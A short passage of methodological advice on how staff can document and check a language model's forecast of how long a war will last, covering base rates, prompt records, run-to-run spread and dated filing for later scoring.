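A language model can fill in the first three rows, and its knowledge of the particular war might improve them. In the last row, staff would have to write that the model has no scored record of forecasting how long wars last. They should also add the exact question they asked, the documents they supplied, and the spread of the model's answers over repeated runs. That spread should not replace the range, because all the runs can share the same mistake.

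If the AI projection is much shorter than the base rate, the staff should name the facts about this war that justify the difference. A war of "four to five weeks" would be in the shortest third of the list. A weak enemy army might be a good reason to expect that, but the staff should also explain why the enemy would stop fighting once its army had lost. They should date the projection and file it before the decision, so someone can score it later.
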